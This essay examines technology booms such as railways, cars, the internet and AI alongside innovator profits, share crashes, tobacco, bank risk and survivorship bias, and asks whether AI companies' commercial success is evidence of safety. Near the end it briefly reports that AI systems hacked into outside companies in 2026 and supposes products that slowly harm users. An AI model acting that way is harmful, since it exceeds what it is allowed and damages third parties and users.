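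Teece, an economist, first argued in 1986 that an inventor's profits depend on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the *complementary assets*, the other things needed to make and sell it, such as factories, distribution, repair services and brands. If copying is hard, the inventor has time to build or buy these assets. If copying is easy, rivals that already own them can sell a similar product sooner and more cheaply. Assets that anyone can rent give their owners little power, but an inventor is at a disadvantage if the important ones are scarce and belong to a competitor.

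*Appropriating the Returns from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2008) applies these conditions to EMI. Its scanner was easy to copy because it combined computing, X-ray and imaging techniques that engineers already knew. The American company GE, one of EMI's first customers, reverse-engineered the scanner and designed a version that avoided EMI's patents. EMI also lacked the complementary assets. It had trouble running its American factory and didn't expect American hospitals to compete with each other by buying the latest equipment. GE could already manufacture on a large scale and had salespeople and repair staff whom the hospitals knew. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think EMI should have licensed the invention to GE for a share of the sales. That is easier to recommend with hindsight, but EMI could have known at the start that it was weak on both conditions.

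A company can also lose customers when it cannot meet demand. In 1998 the biotechnology company Immunex launched Enbrel, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and could not make enough of it. By 2002 Johnson & Johnson had caught up with a competing drug. An AI company with a strong model could similarly lose sales if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted to use it.

Being early can even be a handicap while nobody knows which design will become standard. According to Teece, none of the early makers of steam cars survived the shake-out, although steam cars were at first more reliable than petrol ones. The British company de Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into service before Boeing's 707, but the Comet had serious flaws, and de Havilland had spent too much on it to switch to a better design. Teece chose his cases to illustrate how inventors lose, so we can't use them to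 estimate how often inventors lose. His conditions also explain some successes. Coca-Cola, for example, has kept its formula secret and owns one of the world's most famous brands.

### How much of the value do innovators keep?

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that innovators in American business, excluding farms, kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001, and that almost all the rest went to consumers. Nordhaus based the estimate on a comparison of productivity, prices and profits. He reasoned that if companies kept most of the gains from better technology, their profits would rise when productivity grew, and their prices would fall by less than their costs.

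The share is small partly because innovators keep only about 7% of the gain at first, and competition then reduces their profits by roughly 20% a year. Suppose an invention saves $100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, those savings are worth 100/0.08, or $1,250, today. If the inventor earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, those profits are worth 7/(0.08 + 0.20), or $25, today, which is 2% of the total.

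Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny part of the gains. His figure is an average, but a company with a strong patent or a monopoly can keep much more. The 20% is partly his judgement, and national statistics can't cleanly separate profits due to innovation from other profits. The figure also leaves out gains that engineers and managers take as pay.

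In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $2.8 trillion, based on Anthropic's offer price and FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI. If that were 2.2% of the value they will create, the estimated share that innovators usually keep, the total would be about $130 trillion in today's money, more than a year's world output. Buyers at those prices therefore expect AI to bring enormous benefits, or expect these two companies to keep a much larger share than innovators usually do.

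### Are suppliers a safer choice?

An investor who can't tell which companies will win might buy shares in their suppliers instead. Microsoft is the best example. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, Microsoft supplied the operating system, MS-DOS, under a licence that let it sell the same system to IBM's rivals. Other companies soon copied IBM's machine, and most needed Microsoft's software too. Teece described the IBM PC as "fabulously successful" in the 1980s, but IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel note that Microsoft defended its lead for over 25 years.

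In the late 1990s, the network company Cisco sold much of the equipment that connected companies to the internet, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Many of its customers were young telephone and internet companies spending investors' money. When investors stopped funding them, orders collapsed, and in 2001 Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold equipment. Cisco did not lose to a competitor, and its yearly sales more than doubled over the following decade, but its share price did not return to its March 2000 level until December 2025.

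Tyres also show that suppliers can have their own shake-out. Far too many companies made them, though tyre makers must have looked like a safe bet in 1920 because every new car needed tyres, whichever company built it. Microsoft did better than most tyre makers because customers could not easily replace its product. Cisco's customers could not easily replace its equipment either, but they could stop buying more of it. A supplier needs protection from rivals and customers who will stay in business, and investors can still overpay for one that has both.

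### What this history predicts for AI

AI laboratories seem likely to go through a shake-out like the one among car makers. Training a model is a large fixed cost, like research in Klepper's formula. A model that costs $10 billion to train costs $100 per customer for a company with 100 million customers, but only $10 for one with a billion. The largest laboratories can therefore afford better models, which attract more customers. Anthropic also fits the pattern as a spin-off of OpenAI in Klepper's sense, and so does xAI, because its founder, Musk, co-founded OpenAI.

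It is less clear that the surviving laboratories will earn large profits. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the best and the tenth-best model on a popular ranking had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. The price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT had fallen roughly 280-fold in two years. By Teece's conditions, these trends are a bad sign for laboratories that have little to sell besides a model. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was only about 8% of its revenue. Google is stronger because it has its own models, chips and data centres, and billions of people already use its products. Its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI had the first great success with it. Google's complementary assets may still let it recover, although AI answers could take customers away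 from its profitable search advertising.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has kept far more of what its customers pay. In the financial year to January 2025, about 75% of its revenue was left after the cost of making its products. Its chips are hard to copy, and programmers have built much of their software around them. Nvidia hires outside factories to make its chips, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel list chip designers that do this among the companies that usually keep most of the value of their inventions. But very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so the factories' owners may demand a larger share.

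The comparison with Cisco also suggests risks for Nvidia. OpenAI expects to spend far more on computing than it earns, so part of the demand for chips depends on investors, as demand for Cisco's equipment did. And Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic, so some of its own money may come back as orders. But many of Nvidia's largest customers, such as Microsoft and Google, are rich and profitable, unlike many of Cisco's. They could still reduce demand for Nvidia's chips by designing their own, as Google already does.

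The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can earn money whichever laboratory wins. They can charge high prices while data centres are scarce. But other companies can build them too, and in Teece's account an asset that anyone can obtain gives its owner little bargaining power. The cloud companies' existing customers may be worth more in the long run than their data centres, because a business that keeps its data with Microsoft or Amazon may prefer to buy AI there as well.

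Nordhaus's estimate suggests that AI's users will receive most of the benefit, but companies that use AI may not keep the benefit as profit. If only one accounting firm uses AI to halve its costs, its profits will rise, but if every firm does so, competition will force fees down and clients will receive most of the savings. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, fewer than four in ten companies said AI had affected their operating profit. Companies with something competitors can't obtain, such as a trusted brand or a scarce licence, have a better chance of keeping the gains.

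These predictions are uncertain partly because AI is moving so quickly. The number of American car makers took 32 years to fall from 272 to nine, but the AI transition could end before a similar shake-out is complete. Governments could also decide the winners by taking over a laboratory or refusing to let it sell its best models. And if researchers find a better design than today's language models, the current leaders could lose out, as the steam-car makers did.

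AI could also change how knowledge spreads between companies. Detroit's engineers took what they had learned to new companies, and leading car makers could not stop them. If AI systems do most of the research, departing employees will take less of a company's knowledge with them, and the leader could become very hard to catch unless someone steals its models' weights.

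## How did shareholders fare in those revolutions?

Even a company that survives a shake-out can be a bad investment if its shares cost too much. Investors who bought American or British railway shares near their peaks in the mid-nineteenth century lost roughly half their money within a few years, even though railways were taking over transport in both countries. Passengers benefited whether or not the railways earned what investors expected. Economists still disagree about whether those investors were foolish, and the answer affects what a fall in AI shares would mean.

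### How good news can lower share prices

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows that shares can soar and collapse during a technological revolution even if no investor makes a mistake. In its model, the whole economy uses an old technology while a few small companies try out a new one. Nobody knows how productive the new technology will be, and at first it is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Investors learn from the small companies' results, and after eight years they decide whether the whole economy should switch. Switching is irreversible and costs a tenth of the economy's capital.

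At first, uncertainty about growth raises share prices. At a discount rate of 8%, a share whose next yearly payment is $5 is worth 5/(0.08 − 0.03), or $100, if investors know that the payments will grow by 3% a year. If they think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth the average of $71 and $167, or $119. Average growth is the same in both cases, but the chance of faster growth adds more to the price than the chance of slower growth takes away.

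Now suppose the early results are good, and investors expect growth of either 3% or 6%. The share is worth the average of $100 and $250, or $175. The discount rate has not changed, because the new companies are still tiny. An investor who spreads money across many such ventures loses little if one technology fails. Economists call this kind of risk *idiosyncratic*.

But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will switch to the new technology. After that, if the technology disappointed, wages, old companies and new companies would all suffer together, and investors couldn't avoid the loss by diversifying. The risk has become *systematic*, so investors want a higher return for bearing it. If the discount rate rises to 12%, the share is worth the average of 5/0.09 and 5/0.06, or $69. The price has gone from $119 to $175 to $69, even though the company's prospects are better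 than they were at the start.

The model's formulas contain the same reversal. If the economy rejects the technology, uncertainty multiplies a new company's value by e^(½A²σ²), where σ measures how unsure investors are about the technology's productivity and A increases with the time the technology has remaining. If the economy adopts it, the multiplier is e^(½A²(1 − 2γ)σ²), where γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, which makes the exponent negative. With their other settings, uncertainty adds about 22% to the company's value if the economy narrowly rejects the technology and removes about 75% if the economy narrowly adopts it.

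Shares in older companies fall too, though by less. People in the model still choose to switch to the better technology because they expect it to make them richer overall, a gain that share prices don't measure.

Nobody in the model can predict the fall in share prices. Pástor and Veronesi simulated their economy 50,000 times, and it adopted the new technology in only about 2% of the runs. In those runs, shares in the new companies typically rose and then fell, but across all the runs investors earned the return they had expected. Historians study the technologies that succeeded, so they find a pattern that investors at the time could not have used. The rise and fall are largest when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly, and AI fits both conditions fairly well.

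### Evidence from American railways and the internet

American railways grew from 9,021 miles of track in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860. Pástor and Veronesi find that railway shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%. The railways' *price-dividend ratio*, a share's price divided by its annual dividend, dropped from 24.9 in 1846 to 6.5 in 1857. Railway shares also became more sensitive to the rest of the market. When other shares moved by 1%, railway shares moved by about 0.2% on average in 1850 and 1.8% in 1856, as one would expect if the whole economy was coming to depend on railways.

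The internet boom began in earnest when Netscape, which made an early web browser, sold shares to the public in August 1995. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002, so people who bought at the peak lost about three-quarters of their money. The index's sensitivity to movements in other shares doubled between 1997 and 2002. The economy began to benefit most just after these losses, when productivity growth in American business rose from about 1% a year to 2.5% by 2004.

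This evidence is only suggestive. Before 1848, Pástor and Veronesi have usable returns for at most five railway shares in any month. Investors in 1857 also had other reasons to panic, including an embezzlement at a large financial company and the loss at sea of a government gold shipment. Most importantly, Pástor and Veronesi infer when the economy adopted each technology partly from the price movements they want to explain.

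Pástor and Veronesi also admit that their model can't account for overinvestment. In the 1990s, telecoms companies laid optical fibre worth billions of dollars that was still unused years later. They accept that irrational investors may have contributed to the booms, but doubt that irrationality explains why the shares became so much more sensitive to the market.

### The British railway mania

Britain's established railways were doing well in the early 1840s. Harvests were good, interest rates were low, and between 1843 and 1846 the ten largest companies increased their passenger revenue by 41% with only 25% more track. Investors rushed to fund new lines. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction lagged behind approval, so spending peaked in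 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's budget of £50 million. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

People who bought shares in a new railway paid a small deposit and owed further instalments, known as *calls*, as the company built the line. Share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, but companies kept making calls. They kept building because an unfinished line would earn nothing, and even in 1850 railways spent more than in any year before 1845.

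Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, collected weekly prices for the railways already running in 1843 and for 22 other large companies. The index for each group starts at 1,000 in January 1843.

| | Established railways | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices, August 1845 | 1,717 | 1,158 |
| Share prices, end of 1850 | 734 | 1,126 |
| Prices plus dividends, end of 1850 | 1,067 | 1,566 |

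After eight years, £100 invested in the established railways had become about £107, counting dividends, while £100 in the other companies had become £157. Someone who bought railway shares at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44% by the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, issued at £50, had once reached £120 and were down to £20.

Between 1847 and 1850, the ten largest railway companies increased their receipts by 44% but their track by 110%, so each mile earned about 31% less. Dividends at the established companies rose from 4.4% of the money shareholders had paid in to a peak of 7.3% in 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

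### Were the investors deluded or short-sighted?

Odlyzko thinks the investors were deluded. He argues that for years they ignored reliable figures showing that the new lines would not get enough traffic to pay for themselves. They had drawn the wrong lesson from an earlier boom. Railway shares had soared and crashed in the mid-1830s, but the lines built then later succeeded, and Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes that boom as wildly speculative but profitable. People who ignored the critics in 1845 could therefore point out that the critics had been wrong before.

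Campbell thinks the investors were rational but could forecast only a short way ahead. For each of 417 weeks, he compared the *dividend yield* (the yearly dividend divided by the share price) of railways with that of other companies. Railways looked too expensive in 80 of those weeks. The overpricing disappeared when he allowed for each company's actual dividend growth over the next two years, but reappeared in 41 weeks when he allowed for six years of growth. Investors had forecast the next two years well but missed the decline that followed. Part of that decline was bad luck, since newspapers first reported the potato blight, which damaged the economy, in September 1845, a month after shares peaked.

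Other research weakens two further explanations. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner used investor records to show that very few buyers were naive. Railway insiders also invested substantial sums and did no better than other experienced investors, so they are less likely to have been swindling the public. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) tested Pástor and Veronesi's theory on British share prices and found little evidence for it, though it may fit other revolutions.

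Odlyzko and Campbell mainly disagree about whether investors could have foreseen the overbuilding. Nobody could have predicted the blight, but investors could have added up the miles of railway being approved. In 1845 alone, Parliament approved more than the 2,057 miles open in the whole country in 1843. This supports Odlyzko, although the largest approvals came in 1846, after prices had already fallen. Campbell's main test is also limited to established companies that paid dividends. He finds that new railways were cheaper relative to the money invested in them, but they could still have been too expensive for what they would earn. Experienced investors can make that mistake too, so the scarcity of naive ones doesn't refute Odlyzko.

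### When the winners are not yet in the index

A new technology can hurt an index fund's returns for years. Investors who distrust their own judgement might buy such a fund, which holds shares in nearly every large listed company. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that listed companies are often large, old and attached to old methods, so their shares fall when investors see something better coming. The companies that will replace them are still small and private, and add nothing to the stock market's value until they sell shares to the public or a listed company buys them.

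*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) examines this pattern for computers. It reports that the total value of American listed shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed near that level for about ten years and reached 132% by 1996. Companies that were on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Later entrants included Microsoft, which listed in 1986.

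The stock market's total value can recover without its shareholders recovering their losses. Suppose all listed companies are worth $100 billion and an index fund owns 1% of them, or $1 billion. A private start-up then threatens their business, and their value falls to $60 billion, leaving the fund with $600 million. Later the start-up lists at $50 billion, which raises the market's total value to $110 billion. The fund still has only $600 million, and it must sell some of its old shares to buy the new ones. The gains from the start-up went to its founders and early backers.

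In *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) argue that computers explain the stock market crash of 1973 and 1974 better than oil does. Shares in industries that used a lot of information technology fell the most, while those in industries that used a lot of oil fell no more than others. It is reasonable to doubt that investors at the time foresaw the personal computer, since high inflation and an oil crisis gave them simpler reasons to sell. But the mechanism is plausible even if computers caused only part of the crash.

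It also fits AI in one respect. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February 2026 and its flotation in November, and most of that gain went to private owners. The Korea Times cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Those funds had missed much of the rise, but they had captured some of it through their shares in Google and Amazon, which had backed Anthropic early. They also own companies that AI may put out of business.

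### A few shares earn almost everything

Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor, studied almost 26,000 American shares from 1926 to 2016 in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018). Together, they made their owners about $35 trillion richer than short-term government debt would have. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of that gain, and the other 96% together only matched government debt. More than half of the shares did worse than government debt over their whole time on the market.

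Compounding alone can produce this result. Suppose a share has an even chance each year of rising by 80% or falling by 50%. On average it gains 15% a year, so $100 grows to an average of about $405 after ten years. But a typical share has five good years and five bad ones, which turn $100 into $100 × 1.8⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about $59. Only 38% of such shares make any money. About one share in 18 has eight or more good years, and these shares account for over 60% of the total final value.

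A few rare winners raise the average return, so an investor who buys shares in only one company will probably do worse than someone who buys shares in all of them. This is the best argument for an index fund, even though it leaves out unlisted companies. Someone who bought a few railway or internet shares could lose nearly everything even if the industry did reasonably well.

Holding many young companies through a crash has sometimes paid off. Jovanovic found that American companies that listed in the 1920s were together worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, more than those from any other decade before the 1960s, despite the crash of 1929. In June 2000, he expected the surviving internet companies to make up for the losers "to an extraordinary extent". The Nasdaq fell for two more years, but Amazon, whose shares lost more than 90% of their value, later became one of the world's most valuable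 companies. However, the Nasdaq did not regain its March 2000 level until 2015, and someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years can't count on having 15 years to wait for a recovery.

### Is AI a bubble?

AI spending in late 2026 was smaller, relative to the economy, than Britain's spending on railways in 1847. Odlyzko calculated in 2010 that the railway investment was about 7% of a year's output, equivalent to over $1 trillion for the United States in 2010. By Jaan Tallinn's rough figure of $1 trillion a year, AI spending was less than 1% of world output. It would be about 3% of American output even if all of it took place in the United States.

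Valuations were high by historical standards. Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue at its offer price, and about 34 times at its share price in early December. Cisco was worth roughly 30 times its yearly sales at its peak in March 2000. But Cisco's sales were growing by about half each year, while Anthropic took in seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

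Such ratios are also a poor warning of losses. Shares in Britain's established railways peaked at about 30 times annual dividends in February 1844, when other companies' shares traded at between 21 and 27 times. That gap is too small to look like a mania. Shareholders lost money mainly because dividends later collapsed, so it is more useful to ask whether customers will ever pay enough to cover the spending.

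Suppose the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI assets that last five years. To earn 10% on each trillion, the owners need about $264 billion a year for five years, after running costs. After five years of spending at that pace, they would need about $1.3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in roughly $120 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in a little over two years. If it grew by 30% a year, it would take nine years, and most of the equipment would be obsolete by then. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest because Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI, and buildings last longer than chips, but revenue still has to grow several times over.

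To take in $1.3 trillion from making remote work 10% more productive, AI companies would have to keep about 60% of the gain Epoch AI estimated. Innovators have historically kept about 2%. Investors are therefore betting that AI will do much more than make office workers slightly faster, or that AI companies will face unusually little competition. Either is possible, and an AI that could do most human work would easily justify the spending, but that kind of AI could also cause a catastrophe.

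Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to The Korea Times. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. These promises resemble the calls on railway shares, because Anthropic will owe the money whether or not the boom lasts. But the debt is the company's, whereas railway investors had to pay the calls themselves.

The Korea Times also reports worries about *circular financing*, in which suppliers fund their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though no one outside the industry has paid for anything. AMD and Broadcom, like Nvidia, bought shares in Anthropic. The shares may prove a good investment, but sales to a company the chipmaker funds are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a bank or a hospital.

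Investors were also growing nervous about the industry's debts. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to borrow at some point. Debt could make a crash more damaging to people who own no AI shares. When a company has raised money only by selling shares, its shareholders bear the loss, but when it can't repay a loan, the lender bears the loss and may cut off credit to other businesses. Just under half of the money in American railways in 1850 was debt, and the fall of 1857 ended in a string of bank failures.

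None of this proves that AI is a bubble, because the spending makes sense if revenue keeps tripling for about two more years. It is reckless if growth soon slows to ordinary rates. Campbell's evidence also suggests an outcome between these two, in which investors in 2026 forecast AI revenue correctly for two years and still lose money in the third, when all the new data centres are competing for the same customers.

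### What a crash would show

A crash in AI shares would show that investors expected lower profits or wanted a higher return for the risk, which can happen while AI keeps improving. Britain's railways tripled in length between 1843 and 1850, and the number of web servers rose from about 30 million in 2001 to 65 million in 2005, while investors in both technologies faced losses. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

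To learn about the technology, an observer would have to find out why share prices fell. If customers cancelled subscriptions because AI agents kept failing at their work, AI would be less useful than it had seemed. If cheap rival models had destroyed profit margins, AI might be spreading faster than ever. And if Pástor and Veronesi are right, shares could fall because the whole economy was coming to depend on AI, so it would be wrong to take that crash as a sign that AI was a passing fashion.

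A crash would reveal even less about the danger, which depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. But a crash could change the danger. AI companies that spend more than they earn would have to train fewer large models, which would give safety researchers more time. However, the companies might also cut safety work that brings in no revenue. Tallinn and other donors to safety research own AI shares, so they might donate less. The public might also listen less to people who had warned of catastrophe, because it could associate their forecasts with those of investors who had promised riches.

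## Is commercial success evidence of safety?

A long boom in AI shares, like a crash, may reveal little about the danger. People who use a product every day and keep paying for it presumably don't think it is harming them, but a business can prosper despite serious dangers. Tobacco companies, banks and the businesses of Tsarist Russia all did so for decades, and their accounts contained little warning.

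### A deadly product with excellent returns

Cigarettes killed millions of the people who bought them, yet few investments of the twentieth century did better than tobacco companies. The finance researchers Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton compared American industries in a yearbook for Credit Suisse (2015). Tobacco did best of the 15 industries with figures going back to 1900, returning 14.6% a year up to 2014 with dividends reinvested, compared with 9.6% for the whole stock market. Over that period, a dollar invested in tobacco grew to about $6.3 million, compared with $38,255 in the whole market.

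The researchers warn that their comparison is biased by hindsight, because it includes only industries that existed in 1900 and survived. Nobody in 1900 could have known that tobacco would perform best. But the figures show that a lethal product can be an outstanding investment for more than a century.

Ignorance explains only part of this record. By the mid-1950s, scientists had established that smoking causes lung cancer. Credit Suisse cites a study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, who found that American tobacco shares returned about 3% a year less than comparable shares between 1947 and 1965, as the industry's reputation declined. From 1965 to 2006, when the danger was common knowledge and smokers were suing the companies, tobacco shares returned over 3% a year more than comparable shares.

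Tobacco shares probably earned high returns partly because many investors refused to own them. If such refusals push the price of a share that pays $5 a year from $62.50 down to $50, anyone willing to buy it then earns 10% a year instead of 8%. The fall hurts whoever holds the share at the time and benefits later buyers. A high return can therefore partly reflect investors' awareness of a danger rather than the absence of one. Tobacco companies also benefited because smokers were addicted and kept buying in recessions.

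Amodei's claim that safety sells applies to harms that customers notice in time to stop buying. Most smokers who died of lung cancer had bought cigarettes for decades. An AI product that slowly made people worse at running their own affairs could also sell well for years.

### Profits that were payment for hidden risk

The tobacco companies' profits were real, but part of what banks earned before the financial crisis of 2008 was payment for risks that had not yet led to losses. *The Contribution of the Financial Sector* (Haldane, Brennan and Madouros, 2010) examines the rise in British banks' *return on equity*, which is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' money in the bank. The return was around 7% until about 1970, then roughly trebled to over 20%. In the years before the crisis, almost all of the increase came from borrowing more. The banks seemed to have become far more productive,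 but they were earning no more than before on each pound of loans and other assets.

Suppose a bank owns loans worth $100 and makes a profit of $1 a year. If its shareholders put in $10 and it borrowed the other $90, their return is 10%. If they put in only $4 and it borrowed $96, their return is 25%, ignoring the interest on the extra debt. The bank with more debt looks two and a half times as successful, but a 4% fall in the value of its loans would leave its shareholders with nothing, while the bank with less debt would survive.

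Other companies earned steady fees by insuring against rare events. The American insurer AIG's capital markets business made a total of $2.3 billion from 2003 to 2006, then lost about $40 billion in 2008. At its earlier pace, it would have needed about 70 years to earn back what it lost. Its four years of profits were evidence only that the disaster it insured against had not happened yet. British banks' return on shareholders' money also fell, from more than 25% in 2006 to minus 29% in 2008, according to VoxEU, which uses a slightly stricter measure of that money.

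Official statistics had the same weakness. In the last three months of 2008, when several of the world's largest banks were close to collapse, the measured output of British finance grew at the fastest rate on record. Haldane and colleagues explain that banks charge more interest when they expect more borrowers to default, and statisticians counted the extra interest as output.

*Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report* (Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam, 2023) tested whether high profits can be a warning sign. It studied American banks in the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010 and the regional bank failures of 2023. In all three, the banks with the highest return on equity beforehand tended to have the largest share price falls on the worst days. The link was moderate, but return on equity predicted those falls better than the risk measure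 that regulators require banks to report.

Treating high profits as a sign of recklessness assumes strong competition. If every bank can make the same loans, a bank can earn more in good years only by taking more risk. But a bank with little competition can earn more without taking more risk, and an AI company can earn more because it has a better model. High profits are therefore weaker evidence of recklessness at an AI company than at a bank. Still, an AI company that spends $1 billion less a year on testing and security will report $1 billion more a year in profit until something goes wrong.

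### When society fails along with the company

Shareholders in tobacco companies and banks could lose money, but the law still protected what they had left. Russian shareholders lost that protection in 1917. Taylor (2018), in *The Russian Stock Market Before the Revolution*, estimates that Russian shares returned about 6.3% a year between 1870 and 1914, including dividends, roughly the same as American shares. The figure is approximate because Taylor had dividend data for only 20 companies. At that rate, 100 roubles would have grown to nearly 1,500. The last years before the First World War were especially good, with railway shares more than tripling between 1905 and 1912, but by 1918 all Russian shares were worthless.

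Lending to Russia was hardly safer than buying shares there. The new Soviet government refused to repay the old government's debts, and British and French lenders lost more than 99% of their money, even after limited compensation in the 1980s and 1990s.

An investor could have studied a Russian railway's accounts for years without learning that a revolutionary government would seize the railway. Well-run companies lost as much as badly run ones. Investors did see some of the danger. Hartwell (2023), in *Political violence and financial markets in Tsarist Russia*, matched monthly share prices to records of assassinations, uprisings and other unrest, and found that the violence quickly lowered prices and made them permanently more volatile. But investors who priced in some risk of upheaval still lost everything if they kept their shares.

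An AI company could be in the same position as a Russian railway. It might have honest accounts, satisfied customers and a safe model, and still lose everything because a rival's model caused a catastrophe.

### Why disasters are missing from the record

Someone who studied only markets with long, unbroken records would miss the Russian case. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) shows that studying only the investments that survived produces a spurious relationship between risk and return.

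The table gives a simplified example of how this can happen. Investors in each kind of market earn 4% a year on average, counting the cases where they lose everything, so a riskier market must gain more in the years when it survives.

| Chance of total loss each year | Gain in a year without total loss | Share of such markets that survive 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 36% |
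| 5% | 9.5% | 8% |

A historian who studied only the surviving markets would conclude that the riskiest markets paid more than twice as much as the safe ones. The historian would also see no total losses, even though 92% of the riskiest markets had suffered one.

Real stock markets show a large gap between the most successful survivor and the rest. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 countries. Excluding dividends, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, the highest rate of all, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies an investor's money by about 23, while the median rate doesn't quite double it. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, describes markets repeatedly disrupted by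 war, political upheaval and governments that seized property. Economists who estimated the normal return on shares from American data alone were using data from the century's most successful market.

The problem remains in current data. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that shares did better than bonds and short-term government debt in all 21 countries with continuous records since 1900. But a country where a revolution closed the stock market for decades can't have a continuous record. According to Investment Officer, the researchers do record total losses elsewhere in their data, for China in 1949 and Russia in 1917 and 2022.

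A short record will usually contain no rare disasters, even if it is complete. About four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2026, without an AI catastrophe. If the annual risk had been 1%, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been 0.99⁴, or 96%. If it had been 10%, the chance would still have been 66%. Someone who began with even odds between these two rates should now give the lower one a 59% chance of being right, which is only slightly reassuring. Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and only if the risk stayed constant. AI systems are becoming more capable, so the early years are weaker evidence about the later ones.

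People looking back at their history will never find that humanity died out, whether the risk was large or small, because nobody would be left to record it. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival. Smaller accidents and near misses don't raise this difficulty, because people live to study them.

### How success changes the odds

What commercial success implies depends on how likely it would be in each possible future. *Bayes' rule* gives the new probability of each future by multiplying its initial probability by the chance of commercial success in that future, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the futures.

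In the next table, an investor begins with a 50% chance that AI disappoints, a 40% chance that it is powerful and safe, and a 10% chance that it is powerful and causes a catastrophe. The investor thinks AI companies have a 20% chance of great commercial success if AI disappoints, perhaps because of good marketing, and an 80% chance if it is powerful. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Possibility | Initial probability | Chance of commercial success | The two multiplied | Probability after success |
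|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| AI is powerful and safe | 40% | 80% | 32% | 64% |
| AI is powerful and catastrophic | 10% | 80% | 8% | 16% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% | 100% |

After the companies succeed, the investor should raise the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 16%. Success is evidence that AI is powerful, and AI has to be powerful to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, if the companies fail, the investor should lower the probability to 4%.

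The probability of a safe and powerful AI also rises, from 40% to 64%, so an optimist could cite the same sales figures as good news. The odds of a safe outcome against a catastrophic one stay at four to one. An investor who was already certain that AI would be powerful should therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 20% both before and after the companies succeed.

This result depends on success being equally likely whether powerful AI is safe or catastrophic. Success might be less likely with catastrophic AI, because customers would avoid a dangerous system. If the chance of success were 80% with safe AI but only 60% with catastrophic AI, the odds that powerful AI is safe would improve to more than five to one. Yet the probability of catastrophe would still rise, from 10% to 12.5%, because success would be stronger evidence that AI is powerful than that it is safe. Success would lower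 the probability of catastrophe only if its chance with catastrophic AI were below about 47%. A chance that low is hard to believe after 2026, when sales kept growing even though AI systems hacked into outside companies.

The difference could also go the other way, as it did with banks. If companies that neglect safety can release products sooner and charge less for them, success might be more likely in the catastrophic case. If the chance of success were 80% in that case and 60% in the safe one, success would raise the probability of catastrophe to 19%.

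### Which evidence could tell safe AI from dangerous AI?

An investor can become more confident that powerful AI is safe only from evidence that is more likely if AI is safe than if it is dangerous. In the example, suppose that safe AI and AI that disappoints would each pass a test 90% of the time, while catastrophic AI would pass only 30% of the time. If the companies' systems passed, the investor should lower the probability of catastrophe from 16% to 6%. If they failed, the investor should raise it to 57%. An investor could therefore learn much more from a single good test than from years of sales figures.

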